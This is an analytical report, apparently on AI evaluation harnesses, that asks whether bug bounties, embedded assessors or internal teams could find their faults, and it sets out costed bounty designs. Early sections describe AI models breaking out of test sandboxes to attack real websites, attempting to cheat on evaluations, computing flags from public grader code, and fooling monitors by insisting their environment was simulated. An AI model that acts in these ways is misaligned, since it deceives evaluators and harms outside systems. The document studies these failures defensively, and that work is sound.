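The break-ins occurred in about one run in 23,500, too rarely for ordinary debugging to catch. But the connection was open even when no model misused it, so checking whether the sandbox could reach an outside website would have revealed the fault before the first test.

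Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only when staff were gathering transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had called the incidents closer to a failure of the harness than of the models, but after a longer study it concluded that the models had ignored strong evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the flag. Anthropic still believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four.

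OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also exploited a real website during a test from the same supplier, Irregular. The test had again been accidentally connected to the internet and used a name that matched a real domain.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in tests that began on 25 July, so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another laboratory's models. AISI stresses that no model escaped from a sandbox. The instructions named the systems the models could attack but did not explain what the models could do on the open internet. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

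### Scores that needed a caveat

Most failed evaluations harm nobody outside the test, but they leave the evaluator with a score that may be wrong. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
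| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, that is about 60 runs. If every attempt had succeeded undetected, cheating could have raised its score by up to 12.6 percentage points. The three OpenAI models differ by little more than chance would produce, so the table is not good evidence that one of them cheats more than another.

Evaluators have dealt with affected scores in different ways. METR endorsed none of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a correction lowered IQuest-Coder-V1's score by about five points, and Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI removed ExploitGym from its list of active evaluations.

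Corrections like these often come late. CAISI found many of its cases by searching NIST's historical transcripts, after the original tests were over. By then, people may already have acted on the scores.

### How OpenAI plans to prevent a repeat

OpenAI's plan, published on 26 August, relies mainly on stronger isolation, closer monitoring and attacks by its own models. High-risk tests must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one flaw should not be enough for a model to get out. OpenAI has also removed Artifactory from the system that runs its research sandboxes.

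Whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, a second AI model now reads its reasoning and actions. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might well have stopped the 27 June run.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate the monitor's performance, because the company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeated the claim that its surroundings were simulated so often that the monitors treated it as true. Another set of Anthropic's monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably.

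OpenAI is also building tools that use its models to attack its research systems continuously. This is similar to BenchJack's method and could miss the same kinds of flaws.

OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm before the test starts that each challenge is solvable in principle, and to first have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision.

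The plan does not offer outsiders a bounty for flaws in evaluation systems, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced one since. The company's existing security bounty covers its "infrastructure and products" and pays up to $100,000, but outsiders can't easily test a sandbox that is closed to the public.

### Could a bounty have found the faults first?

A bounty would have been most useful for the flaws in Artifactory. Artifactory is a commercial product, so hunters could have searched their own copies without access to OpenAI's systems. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Pwn2Own Berlin paid an average of about $27,600 per flaw, so eight would have cost about $221,000. That is cheap compared with the incident, and every other Artifactory user would have benefited too.

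But hunters might have found eight different flaws. The agents got past the repaired version in less than two days, which suggests that Artifactory had too many flaws to fix one by one through a bounty. Removing it from the sandboxes was probably the better remedy, and OpenAI could have done that without buying any exploits.

The scoring fault would have been easy to find, because the code needed to calculate the flags was public and the agents did so within hours. A bounty hunter could have reported from the public code that the flags could be calculated, but only someone with access to OpenAI's version of the grader could have known that it lacked the second check. Fixing the fault might not have prevented the attack, because the agents already behaved as though the check existed.

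Impossible tasks are harder to handle through a bounty. A hunter can prove that a task is possible by solving it, but usually cannot prove that it is impossible. The company could offer a reward for solving each unsolved task and treat any that remain unsolved as suspect. It could instead drop the unsolved tasks, but that would weaken the test, because a new model that solves a task no earlier model could solve gives early warning of a dangerous ability.

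Outsiders could not see the internal configuration. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same Artifactory login, and agents that were meant to be isolated could see traces of one another's activity there. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory was not designed to keep its users apart, so a careful reviewer could have spotted the problem from the system's design. Participants in a public bounty could have spotted it only if OpenAI had given them a faithful copy of the whole setup. Irregular's open internet connection would have been easy to find in such a copy if it reproduced the mistake.

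Even a perfect report would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had acted on it. OpenAI might have taken a bounty hunter's report more seriously than an automatic alert, since it would have come with proof and a person waiting for an answer. But by 27 June, OpenAI's staff had evidence of the problem from their own systems, and they let the test continue.

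## Staff, contractors, embedded assessors or the public

The engineers who build a harness know it best, but they are badly placed to attack it because they share the company's deadlines and have usually already fixed the mistakes they can imagine. Outsiders have different habits and fewer obligations to the company, but they can attack only what it lets them see. A company can choose from at least six groups of attackers, but none has both the builders' access and the public's independence.

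| Who attacks | What they can see | Main skill | Independence | What the company pays for | What can become public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the harness | Everything | Knowledge of the code | Very low | Salaries | Whatever the company chooses |
| A separate internal team | Nearly everything | Security, with some distance from the code | Low | Salaries | Whatever the company chooses |
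| Hired testers | What the contract covers | A chosen speciality | Moderate, as they may want more work | Hours | What the contract allows |
| Embedded assessors | Internal material within an agreed scope | AI evaluation | Moderate to high | Computing, workspace and sometimes fees | A report, after redactions |
| Invited hunters | A copy of the harness, in confidence | A record of finding flaws | Fairly high | Valid flaws and triage | What the rules allow |
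| The open public | Only what the company publishes | Extremely varied | High | Valid flaws and much more triage | Potentially everything |

### Testers on the payroll

A separate internal team avoids some of the builders' blind spots without showing the harness to outsiders, and it can attack every new version. But it answers to the same managers as the builders, and they can overrule it or keep its findings private.

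Staff and outsiders also find different flaws. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and independent hackers. The two groups worked in similar ways but got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. A company could close part of the gap by hiring people who have looked for flaws elsewhere. Hiring them is easier for containment, which takes much the same skills as ordinary security, than for graders, which few people outside AI research have attacked.

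Hired testers can fill such gaps, but AI companies have mostly hired them to test models rather than test harnesses. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside labs have used their own methods to examine early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they tested abilities such as hacking and long independent work. This can expose harness faults indirectly, because a sharp difference between an outside lab's score and the company's may mean that one of the two harnesses is wrong. Contractors can also introduce faults, as Irregular did when it left test environments connected to the internet.

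### What embedded assessors may examine

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with staff-like access under a written agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who saw only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Such outsiders could not catch most harness faults either, since the company uses the harness long before it has a model to release.

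In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access of this kind for METR. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that six METR staff had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station in large banks.

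In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but the agreements the company announced with four organisations in November are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

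None of the four published scopes mentions attacking a grader or a sandbox:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the systems that align and control them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitors, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
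- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of selected tests for behaviours such as deception and reward hacking.

Transluce comes closest. Its staff can read many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, so they could well notice undeserved passes and impossible tasks. They are much less likely to notice a containment fault, because they study the quality of the tests, not the security of the machines.

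Anthropic has already let an outsider attack similar systems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At $100 an hour, that work would cost about $12,000. Four months of work by Apollo's team of six would cost about $400,000 at the same rate, so adding three weeks of attacks on the harness to an existing agreement looks cheap.

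### What assessors may publish

Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. According to Syzov, it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. An earlier METR review had weaker protection. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication, although the company redacted nothing.

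Even without a veto, a company can remove a great deal through redactions. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. Its stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers. Redactions were lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies and stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

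OpenAI's assessors face further limits on what they can publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for delays, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on disclosure periods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company's principles include time to fix problems before findings are published.

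Delaying publication of a harness flaw until it is repaired makes sense, since publishing it earlier would teach others to cheat. But the delay does harm if the company meanwhile uses the flawed score to justify releasing a model. An agreement could prevent this by barring the company from citing the score while the flaw remains secret.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders need to see the evidence because the science of AI risk is too immature for anyone to rely on experts' private judgement. Harness exploits are unusually easy for outsiders to check, since anyone with a copy of the harness can run one and see whether it works. Redacting the exploit removes the part of the evidence that readers could have checked themselves.

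Some critics doubt that these assessors are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to step aside. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Money is less of a problem because METR is funded by donations, although companies give it access and computing. These ties matter less for a working exploit than for a judgement about risk, because who found an exploit doesn't affect whether it works, but they could still influence where an assessor looks.

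### Why companies keep tests secret

A private test is valuable because developers cannot train on it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) repeats an early warning from Codeforces, a programming contest site, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. This suggests that it had memorised the old ones.

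Each person who sees a private test makes a leak more likely. If each bounty hunter has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten hunters and 63% with a hundred. Training tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so replacing 500 tasks at those prices would cost $100,000 to $1 million. With a hundred hunters, the expected cost of a leak would be $63,000 to $630,000, which could be more than the rewards.

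Hunters can also leak a test accidentally. Many of them now use commercial AI models, and a hunter who pastes a private question into one sends it to another company. Truong and colleagues describe the same danger in ordinary testing. A model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive the whole question, and the developer can keep a copy.

Professional evaluators take precautions that a crowd would find hard to match. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

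Total secrecy has a cost too, because it keeps hunters from finding faults such as the missing check in OpenAI's ExploitGym grader.

### Publishing the code but not the questions

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which a test's content stays private but its design becomes public. They base this on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

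Truong and colleagues treat the answer key, the rule that compares answers with it and the formula for the total score as content. They use "design" to mean what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Classifying the grader as content is crucial for a harness bounty, because outsiders could then debate whether the test measures the right thing but could not look for ways to fool the grader.

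Developers who know the scoring rule can aim at it instead of the ability it is meant to measure, which is a reason to hide it. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes with a published formula, and Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of one model there and published only the strongest. Secrecy also helps in some economic models, where cautious developers who do not know how much each part of a test counts try to improve on every part. These economic models cover developers who shape their products to suit a test, but not graders with bugs.

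A bounty would work better if the company instead published the code (including the grader) and a few sample tasks, and hid only the real tasks and answers.

| Kind of fault | Could outsiders find it if the code were public and the tasks private? |
|---|---|
| Item fault | Only in sample or retired tasks |
| Scoring fault in shared code | Yes, and they could prove it on a sample task |
| Scoring fault in one task's own tests | No |
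| Containment fault in the sandbox software | Yes, on their own copy |
| Containment fault in the company's own set-up | No, unless it also supplies a faithful copy |

Publishing the code would therefore expose the flaws that affect every task, which matter most for the score. If SWE-bench Verified had been private, publishing the code would not have exposed its many narrow tests.

To estimate how many of its private tasks are faulty, a company could release a random sample of them and then retire those tasks. Suppose the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had kept all 2,500 questions private, then released a random 100 and learned from experts that 26 were faulty. They could have inferred that between about 18% and 35% of the whole exam was faulty, while retiring only 4% of the questions. Readers would not know which of the other questions were faulty, but they could judge how far to trust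 the score. Someone outside the company would have to draw the sample, because the company could pick its best questions.

Publishing code also makes cheating easier, as ExploitGym's public code helped the agents calculate the flags. It would be safer to show the code to a few people first, fix the flaws they find, and then publish it. Hiding a grader indefinitely offers little protection if the model works on the same machine, where it may be able to read the code.

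### Three designs for a bounty

*AI Safety Bounties*, a report that the research organisation Rethink Priorities prepared in the first half of 2023, recommends three kinds of bounty programme. These were meant to expose dangerous behaviour in models, but each could be adapted to find flaws in test harnesses.

| Who runs it | Who can take part | What earns a reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
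| An independent organisation or government | Anyone | A dangerous ability beyond those that evaluators had found | $1 million |
| An AI company with an expert panel | Anyone | Whatever convinces the panel | $10,000 |
| An AI company, with help from security vetters | Trusted hunters by invitation | A broad range of findings in a private system | $100,000 |

Rethink Priorities liked the independent programme best. That design would suit a public benchmark, because anyone can download the harness without an AI company's permission. The invitation-only design is the obvious choice for a private harness. Rethink Priorities suggests letting vetted hunters work in a secure room on the company's premises, where they can examine sensitive material but not take it away. This would greatly reduce the risk of a leak but exclude hunters who cannot travel.

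It estimated that a trial would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take one to six months of a project manager's time. It predicted that bounties on AI models would work less well than ordinary bug bounties, because developers cannot quickly fix a model's behaviour. This concern applies less to harnesses, which are ordinary software, although failed patches in the BenchJack experiments show that some need more than a quick fix.

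Much of the argument for using outsiders is about incentives. Salaried testers may be judging their colleagues' work, and too many findings could delay a launch their employer wants. Bounty hunters earn money only if they find a flaw. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that avoiding bad incentives was one of the biggest advantages of bounties over other kinds of testing.

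Supporters also expect a varied crowd to notice things that staff miss, and the comparison of reports on Chromium and Firefox suggests that it does. A single unusual report can be worth far more than its reward. Rethink Priorities cites an exploit from one of Google's contests that led Google to review a whole section of Chrome's code and find several more vulnerabilities.

Bounties can attract many people for little money. Rethink Priorities estimates about one participant for every $50 in prizes. Hack the Pentagon roughly fits this estimate, although most registered hackers never submitted a report. But many of the people with the skills to find flaws in a test harness may already work for AI companies or evaluators.

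### The case against paying outsiders

OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022 suggests that open calls can take a lot of judging and yield little new information. It attracted 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that no entry had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, though some added examples of known problems. If judges were paid $75 an hour and spent 15 minutes on each entry, judging cost about $28,000, nearly three times the value of the prizes.

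The researcher mainly blamed the design of the contest, and would in future ask entrants for a set of examples that point to one specific problem. The judges at Generative Red Team 2 learned much the same lesson two years later. Harness bounties could avoid most of this trouble by accepting only exploits that run, since a machine can screen those before anyone reads them.

Sceptics have a better argument, which is that the money could instead pay for redesigning a weak harness and then running an automated auditor on it, with no risk of a leak to strangers. Bounty hunters would then have fewer flaws left to find, and each one would cost more.

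This is a good reason to hold the bounty last, but a weak reason to skip it. A company cannot use its own tools and staff to find the flaws they all tend to miss, whereas a single exploit from outside would reveal one. Internal testing also cannot reassure a customer who suspects that the company did not look very hard. If a company only wants a better harness and does not care about proving it to others, redesign and internal attacks may well be enough.

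### When the company is the judge

In most bounties, the company that pays for the reports also decides which ones count. With ordinary software this conflict is limited, because a company that wrongly rejects a report may suffer a break-in later. With a harness, accepting a report can mean withdrawing a good score, while rejecting it may do the company no harm if outsiders never hear about it. The company may also judge reports of undeserved passes more harshly than reports of correct answers marked wrong, which would raise its scores.

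Unfair judging makes an unclaimed bounty much weaker evidence that a harness is sound, and outsiders can't tell whether the judging was fair. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 harnesses had an easy exploit and hunters found 42 of them, so 18 of the 58 harnesses with unclaimed bounties (31%) still had one. Suppose companies wrongly reject half of those 42 reports and leave the flaws in place. Then 79 bounties appear unclaimed, and 39 of those harnesses (49%) have an exploit.

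A bounty can even reduce what the public learns. Rethink Priorities warns that if the rules require confidentiality, people who would have published a flaw may sell it to the company instead. Wang and colleagues were free to publish their results on ten benchmarks because they had made no such deal. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends that judges publish submissions by default and publicly justify any decision to withhold one.

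An independent judge would remove the most direct conflict of interest. The company would deposit the prize money and a copy of the harness with the judge, who would run each exploit, decide whether it met the published rules, and release the number of valid reports even if the details had to be published later. The judge would have a larger role than the third party Ozment proposed to guard against planted flaws. This would also be a stronger safeguard than Transluce's agreement, which lets the assessors take a dispute to the board's safety committee but leaves OpenAI in control of access.

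The judge could not force the company to repair a flaw or to include its most doubtful harness in the bounty. If the company also chose and paid the judge, the judge might be lenient in the hope of being hired again. A foundation or a government could pay instead, or several companies could share the cost.

Sharing the cost of a bounty makes most sense when AI companies all use the same software. Suppose five companies rely on the same grader, an undetected flaw would cost each of them $30,000, and a bounty that found it would cost $100,000. None of them would pay for the bounty alone, but if they split it, each would pay $20,000 to avoid losing $30,000. The Internet Bug Bounty, the charitable fund that paid curl's bug hunters, is a precedent. Rethink Priorities suggests that an outside coordinator run one programme for several AI companies and collect contributions from them.

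A pooled fund would still have free riders, since a company that contributed nothing would get the repaired grader anyway. The fund would be less useful for private harnesses, because the other members gain little when a rival repairs its own test, and the rival would not want them to see the code.

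## The rules a harness bounty would need

The largest AI companies already run bounties for other kinds of flaws, and some of their rules would work for a harness bounty with little change.

### What AI companies pay for now

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Bonuses can now lift the top reward in the company's separate security bounty from $100,000 to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak. Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, paying up to $30,000 including bonuses, according to McDade (2025) in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To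 $30,000*.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Harm through OpenAI's products, such as a hijacked agent | $7,500 | A problem that recurs consistently, with suggested remedies |
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security flaws | $172,000 | A reliable demonstration earns more |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 | An attack that defeats a preset biosafety test |
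| Anthropic, jailbreaks (2025) | A universal jailbreak | $25,000 | An attack that Anthropic can verify |
| Google, AI products | Attacks that change accounts or leak data, for example | $30,000 | A clear effect on security |

The three companies' announced rules don't list evaluation harnesses as either rewarded or excluded. Anthropic also has a public security bounty for flaws in its "infrastructure and code", but outsiders can't reach the sandbox where it tests its models.

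The companies publish few results. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by the time it opened the new programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In the days after OpenAI's safety bounty opened, the technology news site DIGIT found that the company had rewarded two reports, with an average payout of $500. The older security bounty had rewarded 417 reports, with a recent average of $590.95.

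### A critique and its figures

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by early June 2026, argues that these programmes are too narrow and pay too little. By then OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. If the first two rewards averaged $500 and the other four $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total.

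OpenAI's security bounty also averaged less than $600, despite an advertised top reward of $100,000, so a low average is not unique to safety bounties. The six awards are also hard to interpret without knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected. The best guess in the post is that the systems were already fairly robust, but it may also be that few people knew about the bounty or that OpenAI judged reports stingily.

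The post's strongest complaint is about a rule that a problem must recur at least half the time, since a terrorist may need only one success. OpenAI announced that 50% threshold only for attacks that hijack a user's agent or steal data through it. According to the rules the post quotes, OpenAI asks that other problems be consistent but accepts less reliable ones if they do enough damage and the hunter can show they were not a fluke.

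Some of the post's other figures are out of date or incomplete. It lists the biology bounty at $25,000, which OpenAI has since doubled. Its $20,000 maximum for Google excludes bonuses. It lists Anthropic's top jailbreak reward as $35,000, more than the $15,000 and $25,000 that Anthropic announced for earlier rounds. Nobody had commented on the post by 3 June, and none of the companies appears to have replied to it.

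A harness bounty can mostly avoid the problem of rare failures. A model may stumble on a loophole once in a thousand runs, but a hunter who understands the loophole can usually write a script that exploits it every time. The company should ask for a reliable script, but not for proof that a model would exploit the loophole often. A few flaws depend on timing, so even a script can't exploit them every time. If a flaw works in a tenth of runs, 50 runs have a 99.5% chance of showing it at least once and would cost $100 at $2 a run.

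### What the hunters receive

The first rule would entitle each approved hunter to a frozen copy of the harness, including the grader, with only a sample of the private tasks. An independent judge would draw the sample at random, and the company would then retire those tasks and replace them. The copy should otherwise match the real harness, down to the network settings, because tidying it up could remove the flaw hunters are looking for.

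Bounty hunters should finish their work before the company relies on the scores. Anthropic set a precedent with its safeguards in 2024, when it let invited hunters attack a safety system it had not yet deployed. It did the same with an updated version the next year.

The company will already know about some flaws. Anthropic warns hunters that it is working on a broad repair to the permission checks in its coding tool, and that it will probably treat reports the repair would cover as duplicates. This is reasonable, but a company could abuse such a rule by falsely claiming it already knew about an embarrassing flaw. To prevent that, the company should give the judge a sealed list of known flaws before the bounty opens, and any flaw not on the list would count as new.

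### A score without a solution

To claim a reward, a hunter would submit a package that starts the harness in the official way and gets a pass without doing the task. The package would have to work on tasks the hunter had never seen, so that the judge could run it on the private tasks.

The judge also needs to know that the pass is undeserved. One way is to include impossible tasks, such as writing a program that must return two different answers to the same question. Any pass on one of these is wrong, so a computer can confirm the claim without anyone reading the submission.

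If the grader is an AI model, a claimed flaw needs a statistical test. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 2% of bad answers when nobody is trying to fool it. The bounty's judge could add the hunter's trick to 100 fresh bad answers and require at least seven passes, which would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The judge has to choose the answers because, as the judges at Generative Red Team 2 found, a hunter can otherwise keep trying and submit only the failures.

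The bounty should also pay for the opposite error, in which the harness rejects a correct solution, since this can hide a dangerous ability. The rejected solution is the proof, though the judge may need an expert to confirm that it is correct.

### What a flaw is worth

The reward should depend on how many tasks the exploit affects and what the company does with the score. Google uses a similar grid for its AI bounty, in which the most serious attack earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. A harness bounty might use these amounts:

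| Share of private tasks affected | Score used only in development | Score published | Score used in a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | $100 | $250 | $1,000 |
| 5% to 50% | $500 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Over 50% | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

The judge can avoid disputes about the share by running the package on the private tasks and measuring it. The machine should have no network connection, since a hunter's package could otherwise copy the tasks and send them out. A mistake confined to one substitute task would earn nothing, because that task is no longer part of the test. The judge should still treat such mistakes as evidence of how common similar ones are in the remaining tasks.

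These amounts are high compared with the pay for building tests. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offered $100 to $500 for simple evaluations and training environments, and $1,000 to $5,000 or more for complex ones. A hunter who breaks a safety test could earn several times as much as the person who built it. That difference seems right if the test helps decide whether to release a model, but it also gives builders a motive to leave a flaw in the test.

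### One payment for each cause

Anthropic pays a single bounty when several vulnerabilities have the same underlying cause. A harness bounty needs this rule even more, because hunters could otherwise submit dozens of variations on one exploit.

But "underlying cause" is vague enough for a company to exploit. It could blame ten different attacks on poor isolation and pay only once. A fairer test is which exploits the repair stops. After the company fixed the first flaw, the judge would rerun every other exploit submitted by then. Those that no longer worked would count as duplicates. Each of the rest would earn its own reward, unless the same later repair stopped several of them. The company would then have to keep paying if it made only narrow patches, but might pay only once if it moved the grader to a separate machine.

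The hunter who reports a flaw would also earn a bonus, perhaps 20% of the reward, if the fix survives another attack. Some ordinary bounties already reward proposed fixes, but making the bonus depend on whether the fix survives would give the hunter a reason to explain the whole weakness, including the parts the exploit didn't need.

This bonus creates an opportunity for fraud. A hunter could suggest a weak repair, give up the $4,000 bonus and have a friend claim another $20,000 for breaking it. The company's engineers should therefore write the final repair, and the judge should choose the people who attack it. Paying those people by the hour would give them a reason to keep searching if they find nothing at first.

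### Testing containment safely

A sandbox escape on a company's working systems could do serious damage even if everybody meant well. Containment hunters should therefore work only on a copy, on separate machines that hold no real passwords and cannot reach the company's network or the internet. They could prove an escape by retrieving a flag from a second machine that stands in for the outside world.

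The isolation needs checking before anyone starts. The real break-ins that Anthropic found in its records happened in test environments that were supposed to have no internet connection. Hunters will probably use AI agents, and an agent that escapes from the copy could attack real systems. The agents should run inside the isolated system under the same restrictions as the model being tested, and a person should be able to shut everything down from outside.

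In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel opened a public bounty for flaws in the sandbox where its customers run code, some of it written by AI agents. Lagonsin's *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* (2026) reported that Vercel had set aside up to $1 million. The bounty ran for two weeks and offered rewards from $1,000 to $50,000, with the most for a flaw that exposed another customer's data, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026).

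On 3 October, a month after Vercel's sandbox bounty was due to close, the company's chief executive confirmed that a hunter had found a serious, previously unknown flaw in KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeats a report that the hunter earned $50,000, a fifth of the highest reward Google has offered for a KVM escape. 0DIN, which runs bounties on many companies' models, lists only $2,500 for using a model's tools to escape its sandbox.

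If a hunter finds a flaw in the software beneath a harness, the confidentiality rules must let the hunter report it promptly to whoever maintains that software. Vercel, for example, cannot repair KVM for everyone who uses it. The hunter should also be free to claim a reward from the maintainer.

### A small budget

Suppose a company runs an eight-week, invitation-only bounty for scoring faults in one safety test. All the figures below are assumptions except the $2 a run, which is close to what the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paid. The company expects 12 valid reports. That is fewer than the average of about 22 flaws per benchmark that BenchJack reported, because the company should already have removed the obvious ones with its own tools.

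In the first case, 12 of 24 reports are worthless. In the second, 108 of 120 are. The third case is the same as the second, except that the company asks for a refundable $100 deposit with each report. The deposit keeps away three-quarters of the worthless reports and one valid report worth $1,000.

| Cost | Assumption | Half worthless | Nine in ten worthless | With a deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
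| Rewards | One of $20,000, three of $5,000, eight of $1,000 | $43,000 | $43,000 | $42,000 |
| Bonuses for lasting repairs | 20% of all rewards | $8,600 | $8,600 | $8,400 |
| Replacing the substitute tasks | 50 tasks at $500 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Copy of the harness, rules and legal terms | 200 hours at $100 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Independent judge | Fixed fee | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
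| Renewed attack | 80 hours at $100 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Running the test again | 2,500 runs at $2 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Triage at $75 an hour | 6 hours per valid report, 2 per worthless one | $7,200 | $21,600 | $9,000 |
| Handling deposits | 20 hours at $75 | – | – | $1,500 |
| Total | | $131,800 | $146,200 | $133,900 |

The flood triples the cost of triage but raises the total by only 11%, because more than half of the original budget doesn't depend on the number of reports. The total is sensitive to the time each report takes. If rejecting a worthless report took eight hours instead of two, the total would be about $195,000.

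An open call could be much worse, because a thousand worthless reports would take 2,000 hours to check and cost $150,000, more than the entire original budget. GitHub, which hosts software projects, now has both a public and a private bounty. Hale (2026) links this change to a flood of AI-generated reports (*GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

The budget leaves out containment. A $50,000 prize for a sandbox escape would raise the first total to $181,800 if somebody won it, not counting the cost of building an isolated copy.

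### Would a deposit help?

The programmer Bram Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* proposes that hunters pay a deposit of about $100 with each report. His company's engineers have spent a lot of time on worthless reports written with AI. He doesn't object to hunters using AI, and he would return the deposit for any report that was at all earnest, even if it was mistaken.

In the budget, the deposit saves $12,300 compared with the flood, but it also loses one valid report, so the cost per valid report barely falls, from $12,183 to $12,173. If the lost report had been the one worth $20,000, the deposit would clearly have been a mistake.

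A flat deposit also works worst where the reward is highest. Let p be the chance that a report earns a reward R, and D the deposit that its author loses otherwise. Sending the report is worthwhile if pR is greater than (1 − p)D, which means p must be greater than D/(R + D). With a $100 deposit, that threshold is about 9% for a $1,000 reward but only 0.5% for a $20,000 one, so a report with a 1% chance of winning $20,000 is worth sending. Keeping the threshold near 5% would require a deposit of about $1,000, which many good hunters could not afford.

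Cohen acknowledges that dishonest companies could set up fake bounties to collect deposits. One reader suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which removes that motive. In a harness bounty, the judge could also hold the money and decide who gets it back.

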